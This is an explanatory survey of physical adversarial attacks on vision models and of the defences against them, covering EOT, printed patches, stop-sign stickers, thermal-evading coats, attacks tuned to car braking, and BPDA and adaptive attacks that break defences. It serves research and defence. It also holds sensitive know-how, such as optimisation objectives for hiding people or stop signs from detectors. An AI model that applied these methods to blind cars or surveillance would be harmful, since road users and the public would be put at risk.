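Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, agreed that standard examples often fail after slight changes of view, but denied that this makes the models safe. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), includes the changes of view in the optimisation. For a target class t, the attacker looks for the x′ that

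maximises E over r ∼ R of [ log p(r(x′), t) − λ · d(r(x′), r(x)) ]

r is a random transformation, such as a rotation combined with a change of brightness, and R is the range of transformations the attacker expects. E denotes the average over R. The distance d compares the altered and original objects as the camera would see them, and λ sets the weight given to that difference. Athalye and colleagues measured d in a colour space where pairs of colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people.

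The attack estimates the average over every possible view by sampling, because it can't be computed exactly. At each step, the attack draws a batch of random transformations, applies each to the current pattern, averages the gradients and updates the pattern.

Suppose one pattern gives the target class a probability of 0.98 in two views and 0.01 in a third, while another gives it 0.60 in all three. The first has the higher average probability (0.66 against 0.60), but the second has the higher average log-probability (−0.51 against −1.55). EOT maximizes the average log-probability, so it selects the second pattern. This is better for an attacker because the second pattern produces the target label in every view.

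For a solid object, x is the coloured texture on its surface and r renders the object in a random pose. For a fixed pose and lighting, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so it is easy to backpropagate the gradient from the picture to the texture.

Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT in simulation, on Inception-v3 with randomly chosen target classes. For 1,000 flat images, Inception-v3 gave the target label in an average of 96.4% of random views. For 200 textures on ten 3D models, the average was 83.4%, though some textures did far worse. They then 3D-printed a turtle with the target label "rifle" and a baseball with the target label "espresso", adding camera noise and errors in the printed colours to the transformations. The table shows how Inception-v3 labelled 100 photographs of each object, taken from a wide range of viewpoints.

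| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The model labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Two objects and one classifier are a small sample, but they show that a change of viewpoint does not always defeat the attack. Making the attack work across a wider range of views and other transformations generally requires a larger change to the object.

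The turtle attack left open whether physical attacks would work against cars, because it fooled Inception-v3, a classifier, whereas a car needs a detector that can find small and distant objects. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) expected a detector's search for bounding boxes to disrupt adversarial patterns, and described their success as surprising. They fooled Faster R-CNN and YOLO, including with physical objects, but needed large changes to do so.

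### Patches and stickers

An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can confine the change to a small area and make it as strong as the printer allows. Brown and colleagues designed such an adversarial patch in 2017. They optimised one pattern over many photographs, as with a universal perturbation, but also over positions, sizes and angles, so that it would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. In their best-known example, a printed sticker beside a banana makes a classifier label the image "toaster".

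Patches for detectors use nearly the same objective. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, write it as an average loss plus a smoothness term. With the printability term that many attacks also include, the attacker looks for the patch q that

minimises E[ L(f(A(x, q, r)), y) ] + λ₁ · TV(q) + λ₂ · NPS(q)

A places the patch on the image x after a random transformation r, and L is low when the detector makes the error the attacker wants. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of values 100, 200, 100, 200 has a total variation of 300, while 100, 100, 200, 200 has 100. The second row is more likely to remain recognisable when the camera averages neighbouring pixels. NPS, the non-printability score, adds up the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest colour the printer can produce.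 If a pixel has a red value of 255 and the nearest printable value is 220, that pixel adds 35.

Both terms restrict the attacker's choice of patch, so they usually make the patch less effective as a digital image but reduce how much effectiveness it loses when printed. Wei and colleagues note that researchers often don't know how much each simulated transformation contributes to robustness.

Eykholt and colleagues (2018) made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign by putting stickers at chosen places on it. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), includes real physical variation in the optimisation as well as digital simulation. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports high success rates in drive-by tests and presents them as evidence against the sceptics. The tests answer the objection about a moving camera, but only for a model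 that has to name the sign and not locate it.

Other attacks do not alter the object's surface. Wei and colleagues list some that project light or cast shadows onto a sign, and others that put a transparent film in front of the camera lens.

### Hiding objects and inventing them

ShapeShifter (2018) used EOT and iterative optimisation to attack a detector's recognition of stop signs. In the same year, Song, Eykholt and colleagues extended RP2 from classifiers to detectors. Their disappearance attack hides a stop sign from the detector with a pattern on the sign's surface. In their creation attack, a type of appearing attack, a sticker that looks meaningless to people makes the detector report an object that isn't there.

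Later measurements show how much harder it is to make a detector report a chosen false object than any false object. APRICOT is a public set of photographs of real scenes containing printed patches made to cause false detections. In *DISPATCH*, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) ran three detectors on APRICOT's 873 test photographs and counted an attack as successful when a wrong box had a confidence above 0.3 and an IoU of 0.1 with the patch.

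| Detector | Any false object | Chosen false object |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 58.9% | 17.1% |
| RetinaNet | 36.8% | 5.9% |
| SSD | 31.5% | 1.7% |
| All three | 42.4% | 8.2% |

The first column probably overstates the patterns' effect. One of the defences in the same study paints suspected patches black, and Faster R-CNN and SSD sometimes detected the black shapes as objects too. With that defence, the overall rate for any false object was still 33.8%. Some attacks may therefore succeed because the scene contains a conspicuous flat shape, whatever its pattern.

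Hiding a person works much better. Thys and colleagues (2019) printed a pattern on a sheet that kept a detector from reporting a person who held it in front of their body. Ma and colleagues trained new patches with the same method and added them to every person in a set of test photographs. Average precision for people fell from 91.0% to 49.8% on YOLOv3, from 96.3% to 51.0% on Faster R-CNN and from 94.5% to 65.6% on DETR. These patches were 0.2 times as high as the diagonal of the person's bounding box. With patches 0.3 times as high as the diagonal, YOLOv3's average precision fell below 10%.

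They also printed patches for two of the detectors, attached them to a person and examined 600 video frames. The table shows the percentage of frames in which the attack counted as successful, with no defence and with DisPatch, a defence described below.

| Detector | Defence | Indoors | Outdoors, in light | Outdoors, in shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | 99 | 80 | 100 |
| YOLOv3 | DisPatch | 20 | 17 | 26 |
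| Faster R-CNN | None | 42 | 43 | 36 |
| Faster R-CNN | DisPatch | 2 | 9 | 0 |

This test used a confidence threshold of 0.9, so many systems would have reported some of the people it counted as hidden. But the threshold can't explain most of the effect, because with the defence, YOLOv3 found the same person at that confidence in about four frames out of five.

Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches at distances of up to 9 metres and found that they worked less well from farther away and in brighter light. Without a defence, average precision for detecting people rose from 60% at the shortest distance to 85% at the longest.

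### Clothes and heat

Cloth folds as the wearer moves, and a flat pattern on the chest disappears from view when the wearer turns. Xu and colleagues (2020) simulated the wrinkling of a T-shirt, and Wu and colleagues attacked YOLOv2 with clothing in the same year. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* that Xu's T-shirt works only from the front. Later designs cover the whole garment with a pattern, so some of it faces the camera whichever way the wearer turns.

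Printed colours do not work against a thermal camera, which records the infrared radiation surfaces give off. Each pixel has a single grey value that depends on the surface's temperature and emissivity (how readily it radiates heat), so the attacker has to control where the body looks warm or cool. Zhu and colleagues placed insulating patches inside a coat that looks ordinary to the eye. They used EOT and a 3D model of a clothed person to choose where the patches went.

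Eight volunteers turned on the spot in the coat, in an ordinary coat, and in one with randomly placed patches. The table shows the share of annotated people that YOLOv9 missed at a confidence threshold of 0.7.

| Coat | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Random patches | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Optimised patches | 80.1% | 76.9% |

The random coat, which serves as a control, shows that insulation alone accounts for about a quarter of the increase over ordinary clothing and that the arrangement accounts for the rest.

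The attack weakened when the camera's view differed from the simulation. The success rate fell quickly beyond 8 metres, and it dropped from 81% to 61% when a standing volunteer crossed their arms, which covers the pattern on the chest. The pattern fades in weather above about 30°C because the insulated patches approach body temperature. The attack was also less successful against detectors not used in the optimisation, with rates of 50% on YOLOv8 and 19% on DINO, the transformer detector. A second coat, optimised against three detectors together, raised those rates to 68% and 57%.

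A fixed pattern also works better against some backgrounds than others. In *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a fixed general-purpose patch hid people from YOLOv5 in 94% of indoor images and 82% of images in the field, but in only 53% of images in town. The researchers tested a panel whose emissivity changes electrically, so that it can switch between a pattern for open country and one for towns.

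The switchable panel reached 82% in the field and 56% in town with the matching pattern, and 69% and 42% with the wrong one. Matching the pattern to the setting therefore added about 14 points in each, but the panel did no better than the fixed patch in the field and only slightly better in town. The abstract reports up to 91.55% for dynamic patches, well above the panel's results. The best field result for a fixed patch designed for that background was 91.18%.

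### Defences that look for the patch

A patch has to be strong and local, so a defender can look for it. Most defences find the suspicious region and cover or repair it before the detector sees the image. Until recently, researchers tested these defences on different attacks, patch sizes and detectors, so nobody could compare the results. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors, using 94 types of patch and 94,000 images. For six of the defences, the table gives the average precision for people under hiding attacks, in per cent. The mean without a defence was 30.7.

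| Defence | What it looks for | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Blocks unlike those in ordinary images | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Regions that don't belong to their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Patches, with a detector trained to find them | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Areas where pixel values change abruptly | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| SAC | Patches, with a network that outlines them | 60.9 | 20.6 |
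| Jedi | Areas with unusually high entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 |

The three best averages are almost equal, but NutNet has a clearly better worst-case result. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. It also did worse on printed patches than on digital ones because it sometimes misidentified people as patches and removed them from the image.

Defences that located the patch more accurately did not reliably restore more detections. NAPGuard outlined patches best, but NutNet, which was only average at this, left the fewest successful attacks. A defence may need to cover only enough of the patch to disable it, and an accurate outline doesn't help if the filled-in area still confuses the detector. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend judging a defence by the average precision of the attacked object.

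Most defences helped little against natural-looking patches, such as pictures of animals. The benchmark study attributes this to training the defences on too narrow a range of patterns. Earlier work had blamed the patches' fine detail, but the study found that natural and noise-like patches hardly differ in fine detail. Retraining on the new dataset raised average precision by a mean of 15 points.

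A natural patch can be less harmful than a noise-like one even when a defence improves detection less against it. Without any defence, average precision for detecting people was 73.5% under the natural patch GNAP and 36.6% under the noise-like T-SEA. With NutNet, it was 80.5% and 68.0%. GNAP did less damage in both cases, so the defence had less accuracy to restore.

Attackers who know which defence is in use can often evade it. LGS relies on abrupt changes between pixels, so an attacker can evade it by giving more weight to the smoothness term already used to optimise many patches. SAC was also easy to bypass. Jedi held up better because evading it requires a patch with low entropy, which is much less effective against the detector. PAD also resisted attack, but Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a complex model that makes gradients hard to use. Defensive distillation seemed strong for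 a similar reason until Carlini and Wagner changed the loss function.

These defences do little against attacks on thermal detectors. Zhu and colleagues tested seven kinds of defence and two related forms of training against the thermal coat in simulation. The most effective, adversarial training, lowered the attack's success rate only from 86.4% to 75.1%. PAD and SAC each lowered it by less than ten percentage points.

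DisPatch, the defence by Ma and colleagues, repaints the whole image instead of searching for patches first. It uses a diffusion model, a generative model that can fill in missing parts of a picture to match their surroundings:

1. Cover half of the image with a checkerboard mask and let the model fill in the covered squares.
2. Do the same with the opposite checkerboard, so that the two results together give a complete repainted image.
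3. Measure how far each pixel has changed, and divide the pixels into a group that changed little and one that changed a lot.
4. Replace the second group with the repainted version and keep the original pixels everywhere else.

Step 3 always produces two groups, even when the image contains no patch. This does little harm because the replacement for a region without a patch usually resembles the original. Across three detectors and three hiding attacks, DisPatch raised average precision from 68.6% to 89.3%, and precision on clean images rose slightly, from 93.9% to 95.1%. On APRICOT, it lowered the rate of false objects of any kind from 42.4% to 24.8%. It takes 0.32 seconds per image, which is too slow for a car but fast enough for recorded surveillance video.

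DisPatch's adaptive test is less convincing. The attacker kept the original attack loss and added a term that rewards patches that change little when repainted. The two aims conflicted, and the patches became weaker even against an undefended detector. With DisPatch, precision stayed above 90% for one attack and above 84% for the other. A more direct attack, which the reported results don't cover, would compute the detection loss on DisPatch's final output and follow the gradient back through the repainting.

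### A guarantee for one patch

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated threat model can succeed on certain inputs. ObjectSeeker, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2023, gives such a guarantee against hiding attacks. It draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image and, for each line, makes two masked copies, one with each side blacked out. It runs the detector on the full image and on every masked copy. It adds boxes from the masked copies to the output unless a box from the full image already covers most of the same area.

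The proof uses the masked images in which the mask covers the whole patch. The attacker controls no pixels in these images, so the detector's output on them is the same as it would be without an attack. Suppose a patch lies to the right of a pedestrian, and the detector still finds the pedestrian with the right side of the image blacked out. Then nothing printed on the patch can remove that detection.

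To certify an object, the defender checks every position that a patch of the stated size could occupy in a clean image. For each position, some mask must cover the patch and leave enough of the object visible for the detector to find it. A patch in the middle of a person's chest is the difficult case because any mask that covers it also hides much of the person.

The guarantee is only that some box will overlap the object. The box's position may be inexact, and an attacker can still add false boxes. The guarantee also assumes a single patch. When Ma and colleagues put a patch on every person in the image, average precision on Faster R-CNN was 18.4% with ObjectSeeker and 51.0% with no defence. On clean images, ObjectSeeker lowered average precision from 96.3% to 88.6%.

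Zheng and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker on YOLOv3 with one patch, which is within the defence's limits. It reached 69.2%, compared with 32.2% for no defence and 87.4% for NutNet. NutNet's figure applies to the attack tested, and a different patch could lower it. ObjectSeeker's guarantee holds for every possible patch pattern, but only for objects that pass its check. Extending the check to several patches means covering every combination of positions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of patches.

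## What happens when attacks meet complete systems

Most of the results so far are error rates for a single model, such as the share of images it mislabels or of video frames in which it misses a person. In a car, the detector's boxes go to other software, which links them over time and may compare them with a map or a second sensor before the car brakes. In a surveillance network, a person may look at the footage. Any of these steps can correct an error or make it last longer.

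### Tracking and braking distance

A tracker links detections from one frame to the next. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes a tracker that starts to follow an object after H consecutive frames with a detection and drops it after R consecutive frames without one. Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, uses H = 4 and R = 6.

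Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 60% of frames, each independently of the others, and the tracker drops a sign after six straight misses and starts following one after four straight detections. If the tracker is already following the sign, there is about a 5% chance (0.6⁶) that the detector will miss it in all of the next six frames. If it isn't, there is about a 3% chance (0.4⁴) that the detector will find it in all of the next four. The tracker therefore tends to stay in its current state, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to whether the car will stop.

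An attack's success also depends on how far away the car is when the detector finds the sign. The simulated car in the study needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph (48 km/h). It could still stop in time if the detector missed the sign at 40 metres but found it at 20, but not if the detector first found it at 5.

### Stop signs in a simulated car

Wang and colleagues printed stop signs carrying three published attacks: RP2, SIB (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) and FTE (Jia and colleagues, 2022). They filmed each sign along the path a car would take past it, from 45 metres away down to 4, and measured how often the detectors found it. They then simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with detections failing at the measured rates. None of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car cross the stop line.

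RP2 had the highest average success rate, hiding the sign from YOLOv2 71.2% of the time. But that average covers nine distance ranges, and in the five farthest, beyond 20 metres, YOLOv2 never detected even an unaltered sign. Over the four nearer ranges, the average was 35%. SIB also failed because it rarely hid the sign just before the car had to brake. At 30 mph, that was between 15 and 20 metres away, where YOLOv3 still detected the altered sign in 90.4% of frames.

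The researchers then redesigned two of the attacks to account for how the car moves and brakes. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the camera at a size s = fL/D, where f is the focal length. At a steady speed, the number of frames in which the sign has size s is proportional to 1/s², so it appears 40 pixels wide four times as often as 80 pixels wide. Earlier attacks had sampled all sizes equally. The new versions followed the real distribution and concentrated on distances between the braking point and the farthest point at which the detector can see an ordinary sign. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the car crossed the line, compared with zero before the redesign.

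| Attack | Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv2 | 100 | | |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 40 | 100 | |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 10 | 80 | 100 |

The blanks mark speeds at which the car did not always stop for an ordinary sign, so the researchers excluded them. The 10% result also required an extra smoothness term. The car's perfect record in the first test was therefore due in large part to attacks designed without considering how cars brake.

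The attack's success also depended on how hard the car braked. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², a car stops from 35 mph in about 20 metres, and the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 never made the car run the stop sign. At 3.4 m/s², stopping takes about 36 metres, and the same attack succeeded in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system.

Collisions occurred in an average of 47% of simulated runs when the pedestrian wore the adversarial T-shirt that Xu and colleagues designed in 2020, and in 82% with a redesigned version. Wang and colleagues give no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so it is unclear how much of the 47% is due to the shirt.

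All these attackers knew the detector's weights, and the researchers leave open whether the attacks would work on a real car. The simulator also dropped detections at random. If real misses come in long runs, a tracker will lose signs more often than these tests suggest.

### Four commercial cars

Much the same team next tested cars on the market. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four of five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), but they do not say which four. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed RP2, SIB and FTE patches on two surrogate detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

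The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car drove past each sign three times at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which for a speed limit sign is the moment the car passes it.

| Car | Sign | Remembers a sign for 60 seconds | Patches that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
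| 2 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between research models. The low average understates Car 2's vulnerability, because both successful patches hid the stop sign from it in all three runs. The researchers reported their results to all the manufacturers and agreed not to name the models. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), claimed consistent success against one commercial system in real driving conditions.

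Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory of detected signs may be a major reason for the low success rate. To test for this memory, they showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign, whereas an ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds. A hiding attack on such a car has to prevent detection until the car reaches the sign, because even one brief detection is enough for the attack to fail.

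The results fit this explanation only partly. Car 1 resisted all six patches without such a memory, while Car 2 had one and was the only car fooled by any patch. The cars must differ in other ways that affect their resistance, perhaps in their detectors, which the researchers could not inspect.

### Success rates that allow for memory

Wang and colleagues propose two measures that estimate the effect of memory from tests on ordinary detectors. They divide the approach to the sign into segments of length ℓ and measure fᵢ, the share of frames in segment i in which the attack succeeds. If a car travels at speed v and needs time t to memorise a sign, it has k = ℓ/(vt) chances to do so in each segment. A hiding attack has to succeed at every chance, but an appearing attack needs only one:

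SysHA = Πᵢ (fᵢ)ᵏ

SysAA = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)ᵏ

With five chances and a success rate of 50% at each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%.

When the attacker knew the detector's weights, RP2 succeeded in 56.8% of frames but had a SysHA of only 6.6%. The corresponding figures were 47.5% and 5.2% for FTE, and 87.1% and 45.1% for SIB. SIB's appearing version succeeded in only about a third as many frames as its hiding version but reached a SysAA of 87.6%. When the attacks had to transfer to other detectors, the appearing version again scored higher than the hiding version, at 64.2% compared with 12.4%. A refinement that raised RP2's per-frame appearing rate by 22 percentage points added less than two points to its SysAA, which was already 98.2%.

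These formulas also suggest that the car-park test was unusually hard for a hiding attack, and that the same patches might do better on a road. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and less than 4 at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign and the attack succeeds 90% of the time throughout, SysHA is 9% at the lower speed and 68% at the higher one.

The formulas treat each chance as independent, which is doubtful. In the car tests, every combination of patch, sign and car either worked all three times or failed all three times, so success may depend less on luck at each moment than the formulas imply.

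### Projected objects and second sensors

Memory makes a false sign more effective, and the sign doesn't need an optimised pattern. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed this in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), an attack on cars' driver-assistance systems. According to *Ghost Attack* (2026), they briefly projected flat images of pedestrians and road signs onto the surroundings to make a car's vision system take them for real objects.

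*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) used a projector to put false lane markings on a track. It points out that such phantoms exploit what the model is meant to do. For example, a detector that finds a pedestrian in a clear picture of one is working as designed. The system goes wrong when it treats every detected pedestrian as a solid body, and training the detector to resist small pixel changes would not correct that.

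The consequences of an attack depend on what the system controls. According to *bAdvertisement* (2022), a study of phantom signs hidden in printed advertisements, a basic driver-assistance system would give a false alert, while a more automated one would brake suddenly or swerve.

A second sensor could catch some of these errors. In their 2023 study, Wang and colleagues suggest checking camera detections against LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and would detect no object where there is only a projected image. But LiDAR can also be fooled. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors created false LiDAR obstacles that made a car running Autoware stop. A map could also supply a sign that the camera missed, but no map contained the temporary signs in the car-park test. Wang and colleagues also found no evidence that sign recognition used anything except the camera in 12 of the 13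 brands that had it.

### A patterned car and Flock's cameras

In August 2026 the security researcher Bill Swearingen brought a Toyota Yaris covered in a computer-generated pattern to Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The target was Flock's roadside cameras, which read number plates and identify a car's make, model and colour. According to Caradisiac's *Ce hacker a trouvé comment rendre une Toyota Yaris presque invisible*, Swearingen says a Flock camera filmed the car but the software failed to recognise it as a vehicle.

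The evidence for this is his own account and, as Caradisiac notes, a single public test. A convincing test would have to compare the car with and without the pattern over many passes, because Flock's cameras make mistakes even without it. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* mentions a Californian town where the cameras read only 29% of plates correctly, although reading a plate is harder than noticing a car.

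Jalopnik also reports Swearingen's claim that his patterns defeated 11 open-source algorithms, and concludes that they can fool Axon body cameras and devices running Clearview AI. That doesn't follow, because most patches computed on open models failed in the tests on commercial cars. Swearingen is raising money by selling clothing with such patterns, but Auto.cz's *Jde zmást dopravní kamery legálně?* points out that the real-world test used a car, not a person.

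Even if the pattern works, a person who watches the footage will see the car. Auto.cz reports that operators rely on software because nobody can watch every camera's recordings. The pattern could therefore hide the car from an automatic search of the whole network, but not from an investigator who already knows which recording to check.

### What real attackers do

Evidence that criminals use optimised attacks is scarce. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

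They then examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent web pages. In July 2022 the detector could not classify some 9,000 pages with confidence and passed them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in its training data. From a small subset of the rest, the researchers collected 100 evasive pages made with decades-old techniques. Vassilev and colleagues cite the study in the NIST taxonomy, but they put the number of uncertain samples at 4,600. They describe the techniques as cropping, masking and blurring images, with no optimisation.

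Neither total is the share of pages that were attacks, because the researchers examined only some of the pages closely. Optimised attacks are also unlikely to show up among the pages the classifier was uncertain about. Biggio and colleagues had advised attackers in 2013 to go well past the decision boundary, where the model is confidently wrong, and such a page would never have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

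Apruzzese and colleagues' argument about the money and effort that attacks take is stronger. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors whose workings were hidden, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winning team submitted last and the third-placed team submitted first, so the number of queries did not reflect the time people spent. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

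Complete systems make attacks even harder. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, and an attacker has to get past all of them. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. The filter also takes time to reach a decision, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn from each attempt.

### Is the threat overstated?

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks are not worthwhile for software that detects network intrusions, because outsiders cannot see the model's weights and operators do not let them query it. The argument is weaker for products sold to the public, because an attacker can, for example, rent a car and test adversarial patches on it in private, much as Wang and colleagues did.

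Worst-case tests are worth running however rare such attacks are now, because a system's resistance to existing attacks is weak evidence that it will resist the next one. In the simulated car, the failure rate rose from zero to about 70% once the attack took account of braking and distance. Similarly, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that new attacks designed for specific defences got past seven of the nine it examined.

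Apruzzese and colleagues expect attackers to choose the easiest method that works and defenders to deal with the likeliest threats first. For a phishing filter, that means handling cropped and blurred images before images optimised to fool the model. But if a defence blocks the simple tricks, optimisation may become the easiest method left. Optimisation is also more worthwhile against a mass-produced product, because a patch that reliably fools one car will probably fool others running the same software.

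## How attacks are used to measure robustness

To measure a model's robust accuracy, experimenters count the share of test images on which every attack they tried has failed. This figure is an upper bound on the share that would withstand any change within the budget, because the attacks may have missed a change that would fool the model. A better attack can lower the figure but not raise it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way round a defence, while the defender has to show that there is none.

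Some researchers recommend running many attacks and counting an image as robust only if it withstands all of them. If two attacks each fail on 40 of 100 images, but only 25 images withstand both, robust accuracy is at most 25%.

A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy, to complement the upper bound that attacks give. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, lists a small CIFAR-10 network with a proof that it labels 32.24% of test images correctly under every L∞ change of up to 8/255. The best attack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so the true value lies between these two figures. But the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Most models in the ranking have no such proof, so estimates of their robustness depend on the quality of the attack.

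### Masked gradients

A defence masks its gradients if they do not lead towards nearby adversarial examples. Defensive distillation did this by making the logits so large that the computed gradient rounded to zero. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call masked gradients "obfuscated" when the design of the defence makes masking unavoidable, and trace this to three causes. A step that has no derivative, or one that causes rounding errors, leaves the gradient missing or wrong. Randomness inside the defence makes each gradient a single noisy sample. If a defence runs a network many times in a loop, computing the gradient means multiplying so many derivatives that the product vanishes or explodes.

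Thermometer encoding, a 2018 defence, illustrates the first cause. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually alters none of these digits and otherwise flips one abruptly, so an attacker has no slope to follow. Its designers built a special attack for it and reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or 80% with adversarial training added.

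To get past such steps, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It works as follows:

1. Run the image through the complete defended model, including the troublesome step g, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient backwards through the network as usual, but at g use the derivative of a smooth function whose outputs are close to those of g.
3. Change the image along this approximate gradient, as in PGD, and repeat.

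Many defences clean up the image before classifying it, for example by compressing it, so g(x) is close to x. The smooth substitute can then be the identity function, which has a derivative of 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at the point g(x)

Suppose g rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, so that 0.43 becomes 0.4. The true derivative is zero. If the loss rises with the rounded value, BPDA still raises the pixel, and once the pixel passes 0.45 the classifier receives 0.5 instead of 0.4. The approximation makes each step less exact, so the attack often needs more steps. Keeping the real g in the forward pass also matters, because for some defences an attack that used the substitute in both passes failed completely or worked far less well.

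BPDA reduced the accuracy of a network with thermometer encoding from 50% to 0%. When the network also had adversarial training, BPDA reduced its accuracy from 80% to 30%, below the 47% of a network with adversarial training alone. The defense's designers had trained their network on examples from their own weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

Defences that use randomness require a different attack method, averaging over transformations (EOT), which is also used in attacks with physical objects. One defence randomly resized and padded each image. The strongest attack its designers tried left 32.8% of the images correctly labelled, and they dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. An attack that averaged the gradient over many random resizings reduced the share of correctly labelled images to zero.

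Of the nine defences in the study, all from the ICLR conference of 2018, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Six of these failed completely and one partly. The other two withstood the attacks. Both were forms of adversarial training, and the accuracy originally reported for one of them was only 16%.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also list five results that should make a reader suspect masking:

- A single gradient step succeeds more often than many steps.
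- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

None of these signs should appear if the white-box attack works properly. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Its designers' white-box attack left its accuracy at 80%, but adversarial examples made on another model reduced it to 67%. Researchers have since treated passing this checklist as proof that a defence is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that some defences mask their gradients without showing all the signs.

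### Attacks made for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed after a defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. Hardly any papers on defences tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether the defences had improved. They took thirteen from leading conferences and broke them all with existing techniques, reducing accuracy well below the published figures.

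One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, is designed to mask its gradients. In each layer it keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Even a tiny change to the image alters which activations survive, so the loss jumps between plateaus, and the gradient on one plateau doesn't show where the next one lies. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at every step of their attack. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%, so here too the added defense had removed the robustness that adversarial training provides on its own.

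Another defence tries to recognise adversarial examples by adding random noise to the input and watching how the logits move. It catches standard attacks for opposite reasons. PGD makes the model abnormally confident in the wrong class, while attacks that look for the smallest change stop right beside the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the label. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both by choosing an unaltered picture xₜ from another class and imitating its logits:

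minimise ‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖²

The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector, which had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, flagged 17% of the attacks. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector flagged none, which is below its false alarm rate on ordinary pictures.

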